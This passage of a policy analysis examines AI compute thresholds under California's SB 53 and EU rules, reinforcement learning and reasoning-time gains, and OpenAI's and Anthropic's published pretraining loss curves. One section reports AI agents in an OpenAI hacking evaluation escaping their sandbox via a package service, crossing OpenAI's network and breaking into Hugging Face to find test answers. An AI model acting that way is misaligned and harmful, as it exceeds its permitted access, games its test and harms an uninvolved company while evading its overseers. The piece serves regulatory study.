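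McCandlish gave no compute totals for individual models, so it is unclear how much the disclosure weakens the case for the threshold. If a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is probably slightly too high, but if it took 10^25, the threshold has probably stopped working. It is also unclear which of the models advanced the frontier, or on what tasks.

It also matters whether the figures include post-training. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and if McCandlish did too, most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside the definition. If the figures cover only pretraining, adding post-training could put some of the models over the threshold. Outsiders can't tell which is true without the totals. They also can't tell whether any of the models learned from a larger unreleased one, in which case the largest run would have produced the new abilities first.

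Even if some of its models fell below the threshold, Anthropic would still be subject to the law, because one model above 10^26 is enough to trigger the company-wide duties. But the duties for each new frontier model, such as publishing a report on it, would not apply to the smaller models. A model between 10^25 and 10^26 would still be above the EU's threshold.

### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

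A different gap in SB 53 had already attracted attention that summer. On 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed ten days later that the agents were its own. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until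 they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

It would be easy to take this as a failure of the compute threshold, but the public accounts locate the problem in SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident". The law has four categories:

| Reportable incident | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, causing death or injury | no, nobody was hurt |
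| A catastrophic risk materialises, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | no, the known harm was far smaller |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | no, nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | disputed |

The last category excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read it more narrowly. Their reading is closer to the text, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company.

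Arnold and Llerena think the other conditions are harder to meet. The models may have been deceptive, or may just have used every means available to solve the task, and public reports don't show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. It is also hard to prove that a break-in with limited damage shows a materially greater risk of mass casualties. They conclude that the law arguably didn't require a report. The state said that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

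A lower compute threshold would have changed none of this. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold but defined an incident more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That definition might have covered the breach, though lawyers could have argued about the risk under it too.

The category for deception applies only to a "frontier model", so training compute can determine whether an incident is reportable under it. A smaller model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, could deceive its developer, escape and demonstrate a serious new danger without creating a reportable incident under that category. McCandlish's statement suggests that this is a realistic possibility.

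*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking California to strengthen it. In November the state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations drawn up with outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones: baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing through training and deployment, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Standards that applied to every AI company would make the compute threshold less important, because a model below it would no longer escape all the rules.

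SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the figure every year and deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The aim is a definition that "applies to foundation models at the frontier". The department took public comments until June 2026, before the breach and well before McCandlish's statement.

In its review, the department has to reflect technological developments, and given McCandlish's statement, that is a reason to lower the FLOP figure or add a test of capability. But the law's other criteria favour compute over test scores. A lower FLOP figure satisfies those criteria too, though it also covers more models that are far from the frontier.

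### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed the lower figure for federal law. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

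Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. This time he argued that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a low threshold could protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that Sacks put leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

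Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is within reach of start-ups. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of the cost of such a run was about $7 million. The Centre for the Governance of AI expects more than a hundred models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

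The figure of 10^27 is less convincing as a description of the frontier. It may be right for the very largest runs, but if most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26, a threshold near 10^27 would miss them. To cover those models by compute alone, legislators would have to set the threshold below 10^26, which would also cover less capable models whose developers used the same compute less efficiently.

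Algorithmic progress is another argument for Anthropic's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 in October 2023. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, 10^25 FLOP was enough for the same performance by early 2026, and about 4 × 10^24 was enough by December 2026. If it halves every 14 months, the December figure is 1.6 × 10^25. Anthropic's threshold is therefore roughly the 2023 threshold adjusted for better methods, a little lenient under the eight-month estimate and a little strict under the 14-month one.

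That defence works only if the threshold is supposed to mark a fixed level of danger. Sacks asked whether 10^25 is "still the frontier", which assumes that the law should cover whoever currently leads. If so, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also treats the frontier as a small group of highly capable models and warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign ones. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a better one, and biological attacks are among the dangers Amodei cites.

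A revenue or spending test, like those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, could settle part of the disagreement without changing the compute figure. A threshold of 10^25 combined with such a test would cover the smaller Claude models and exempt most start-ups, but it would also exempt a start-up with a dangerous model.

Whatever definition Congress chooses could also apply in California, because the state's review has to align its definition with any federal one to the extent that this fits the purposes of SB 53.

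## Reinforcement learning and reasoning time: capability that pretraining loss does not show

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining. Since late 2024, developers have also improved their models by training them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and by having them write out long reasoning before they answer. Neither method changes the loss of the pretrained model, and the extra reasoning doesn't add to the model's training compute.

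### How a model improves while its loss stays the same

In pretraining, a model learns to predict whatever comes next in a text, including mistakes that people often make. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. The model is now far more useful, but pretraining had already given it much of what it needed. Raschka says that post-training lets the model access knowledge it gained in pretraining.

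Companies measure pretraining loss on the base model, as it is before this later training, so the figure can't reflect any of these gains.

A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter shows how large they can be. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1, at its high reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
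| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5, hard competition problems | 50% | 95% |

The essay estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Under the 2020 law, 10% more pretraining compute would have lowered loss by about 0.5%.

This comparison relies on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. The table also combines the effects of training and longer reasoning, because o1 spends more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because its scores come from the same model at different points in one training run. It solved 10% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model.

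Outsiders know much less about how these gains scale than about how pretraining scales. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published charts showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for time spent reasoning. The compute axes had no numbers, so outsiders couldn't fit a scaling law to the results. The trend must also flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

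The gains are uneven too. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible reason is that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of that kind. If so, a regulator can't assume that a given amount of reinforcement learning improves every skill by a similar amount.

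### How fast reasoning training grew

In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep growing that fast. If it began with a tenth of pretraining's compute, it would have caught up within four to seven months at those rates. After that, a developer could have kept up that growth only by multiplying its total compute tenfold every few months.

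Those figures are out of date, and no leading developer has published a newer breakdown. The best recent count is for Thomson Reuters's much smaller model, where reinforcement learning and its scoring took 44% of the company's own training compute.

Heavier use of reinforcement learning can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and less capable model. It expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

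### Should post-training count?

Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024 that compute thresholds should count only pretraining. Researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pretraining, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to total training compute.

The second reason no longer holds for reasoning models. Reinforcement learning also doesn't need many problems to use a lot of compute. Producing an answer takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about 6 more. Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. The total is

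8 × 10^11 × 64 × 100,000 × 10,000 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is a little under 1% of the compute needed to pretrain the same model on 10 trillion tokens. If the model's attempts at the same problems were ten times longer, the share would be nearly 9%.

Their first reason is still correct, but leaving out post-training doesn't solve the problem it describes. Pretraining operations and reinforcement learning operations improve a model at different rates, so a single total mixes two kinds of compute. If o1 began as GPT-4o, counting its reasoning training would raise the total by less than 10%, which hardly reflects the difference between the two models' scores. Leaving it out would give both models the same total.

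*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, which Pistillo wrote with Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI, suggests that the United States compromise by counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. This would spare the many developers who make small adjustments to existing models, but still catch a developer who disguises further pretraining as fine-tuning.

The figure of 15% comes from a calculation about loss. Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2% fall in loss as the smallest reliable improvement, assume that loss falls as compute to the power 0.15, and get

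0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute. But in the Chinchilla formula, an exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the part of loss above the floor. For a model like Chinchilla, with a predicted loss of 1.94 and a floor of 1.69, lowering total loss by 2% would take about three times the compute.

A rule based on loss is also a poor test for reinforcement learning, whatever the right percentage is. R1-Zero's training would count under the 15% rule, but o1's probably would not, even though o1's scores rose sharply.

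The EU's guidelines and California's SB 53 now count reinforcement learning in full, which is probably the better choice because developers can no longer avoid a threshold by moving compute between stages. The 2025 Epoch AI essay points to one remaining gap, reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and strongly affect what it learns. The EU's total excludes the compute used to train reward models, though OpenAI researchers credited them, along with a "universal verifier", for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

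### Exchanging training compute for reasoning time

A model can also use more compute when it answers. The simplest method is to sample many answers and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98^k

which is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. To benefit, the user needs a way to recognise the right answer. That is easy for a program with automated tests and hard for an essay. Long reasoning works differently, since the model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again within one answer, but it also uses more operations per question.

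In 2023 Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how far this compute can stand in for training. "Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes" adopts their estimates and adds examples from two benchmarks:

| Tasks | Increase in compute per answer | Equivalent saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Mathematics and coding, at the limit | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
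| One mathematics benchmark | 10 times | 5 times |
| One coding benchmark | 1,000 times | more than 100 times |

On most tasks, performance levels off after the first row. These estimates predate today's reasoning models, which are trained to use long answers, so the exchange rates have probably changed.

Take a compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It has about 90 billion parameters and needs roughly 10^11 operations per token. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat a thousandfold increase in its compute per answer, to 10^14, as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training, which would make it a 10^26 model for legal purposes. (In their own example the increase is to 10^15, which is ten thousandfold, although they call it three orders of magnitude.)

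A threshold on training compute would miss any capability the model gains by reasoning longer. Its training compute stays at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, however long it reasons, and a customer may decide months after release to let it reason longer.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the loophole may be unattractive, because a developer who saves on training then pays more for every answer. This is a good argument for products with millions of users, but it is much less reassuring when someone wants to find a single flaw in a bank's software and may be willing to pay a thousand times the usual price for one answer.

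Adding the equivalent training compute to a model's total, as they propose, would be difficult to enforce. Hundreds of models have used more than 10^23 FLOP, and any of them could reach a higher level with enough reasoning. *Beyond Training* adds that cloud companies can check the few large customers who rent thousands of chips for weeks, whereas requests to a finished model are small, very numerous and often automated. Monitoring those requests would also intrude on users' privacy. It would be more practical to test models with ample reasoning time, so that the results show what a determined user could get out of them.

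### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026, leading developers publicly discussed whether pretraining loss could itself serve as a limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the base-model losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. He argued that most techniques for building AI products only make use of an intelligence that comes from prediction, or equivalently from compressing a very large body of data. On this view, loss is the measure to watch. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

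Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance was a successor to current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. He expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but said he did not know what they would be.

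Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the curve for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to it, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

With loss near 0.9, these rates are roughly 2% and 17% a year. The 2020 exponent would give about 8% if compute grew fivefold a year. The exponent may be different for OpenAI's test text, but no single exponent fits both periods if compute grew steadily, so either OpenAI's pretraining compute began growing faster or its methods began improving faster. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that OpenAI's compute had not been growing steadily. This supports gw's account of a delayed round of larger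 runs but doesn't rule out better methods.

The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried about this and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. That change came two years before February 2026, so although it could distort the early part of the curve, it could not have caused the recent fall.

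The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and newer models train on more code, so they might improve on it faster than on other text. Vladimir Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated across 19 models with public parameters, which somewhat reduces this concern.

The flat part of the curve may be more important for compute thresholds than the steep part. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. A regulator tracking only pretraining loss would have concluded that the models had made very little progress.

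### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by welcoming OpenAI's disclosure and publishing Anthropic's own curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Anthropic's best released model.

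Kaplan saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which the Chinese news site ifeng sets out in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures side by side:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
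|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly identical losses, which fits Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show the same pattern over a smaller range. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

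The scores come from an index run by one of OpenAI's competitors, but the gaps are large and are consistent with the public test results for o1. The scores don't show how much of each gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer could, with almost no effort, make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, for example by changing how it trains the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could otherwise be extremely capable. Replying to a similar objection, Davidmanheim says pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, but accepts that a developer could easily sabotage it on a particular text. Both points can be true, because companies that want the limit to work could easily report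 an honest figure, but a law also has to cover companies that don't want it to work.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks the risk of models acting against human intentions may be greater. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train.

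Ivanov tried to measure how much progress could continue under a limit on loss. He predicted each open model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect could well be smaller, because none of these developers faced such a limit, and one that did would put more effort into post-training.

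Kaplan would keep loss as a measure alongside the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also mentioned "other measurements", so the two disagree less than the headlines about the exchange suggest.

### Why the two curves can't be put on one chart

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company tests its models on its own text. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, which is why OpenAI can report losses of about 0.9 when the 2020 and 2022 papers put the floor for web text near 1.7.

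The units differ as well, because loss is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln p over the passage is 240 for both.

| | Tokens in the passage | Loss per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 250 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Company B | 320 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Company B's model looks much better per token, although it predicts the passage no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so Anthropic would reach a single per-token limit sooner. Several people at OpenAI replied that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing by characters does remove the difference in units, but the companies would still need to use the same text.

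Agreeing on a text is hard. A published text can end up in the companies' training data, and if one company keeps the text secret, its rivals have to trust that company or let it run their unreleased models. An independent tester could hold the text and run every model on it, as Ivanov in effect did with open models, but the tester would need access to each company's base models.

### Would loss be a better legal trigger than compute?

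Loss has one large advantage over compute because it reflects better pretraining methods. If a company reaches a given loss with a tenth of the usual operations, its FLOP count falls but its loss doesn't change. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Loss would also be a better measure for overtrained small models and mixture-of-experts models, whose FLOP counts can mislead in opposite directions. A loss threshold could cover the 2026 Claude models that took less than 10^26 FLOP.

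OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs, so a developer could notify a regulator of a model's predicted loss before training begins. Checking that prediction would be much harder than checking a planned FLOP count, because the regulator would have to examine the company's small-scale experiments and trust that the full run would follow the same recipe.

Choosing a loss threshold would be no easier than choosing a compute threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki didn't name any in his own forecast for 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models would pass through that range in about seven weeks at the rate since February 2026, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. Ivanov's results also imply that a loss threshold would go out of date, because models with the same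 loss become more capable every year.

The commentator Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, would rather limit compute directly, partly because a limit on loss leaves companies free to accumulate better algorithms. That argument concerns a cap meant to slow development. For a law that only selects models to examine, compute is still the more practical trigger, and reported loss would help catch efficient models below the compute threshold. Neither measure would have distinguished GPT-4o from o1. Telling them apart requires testing the finished models, after any reinforcement learning and with as much time to reason as a user could give them.
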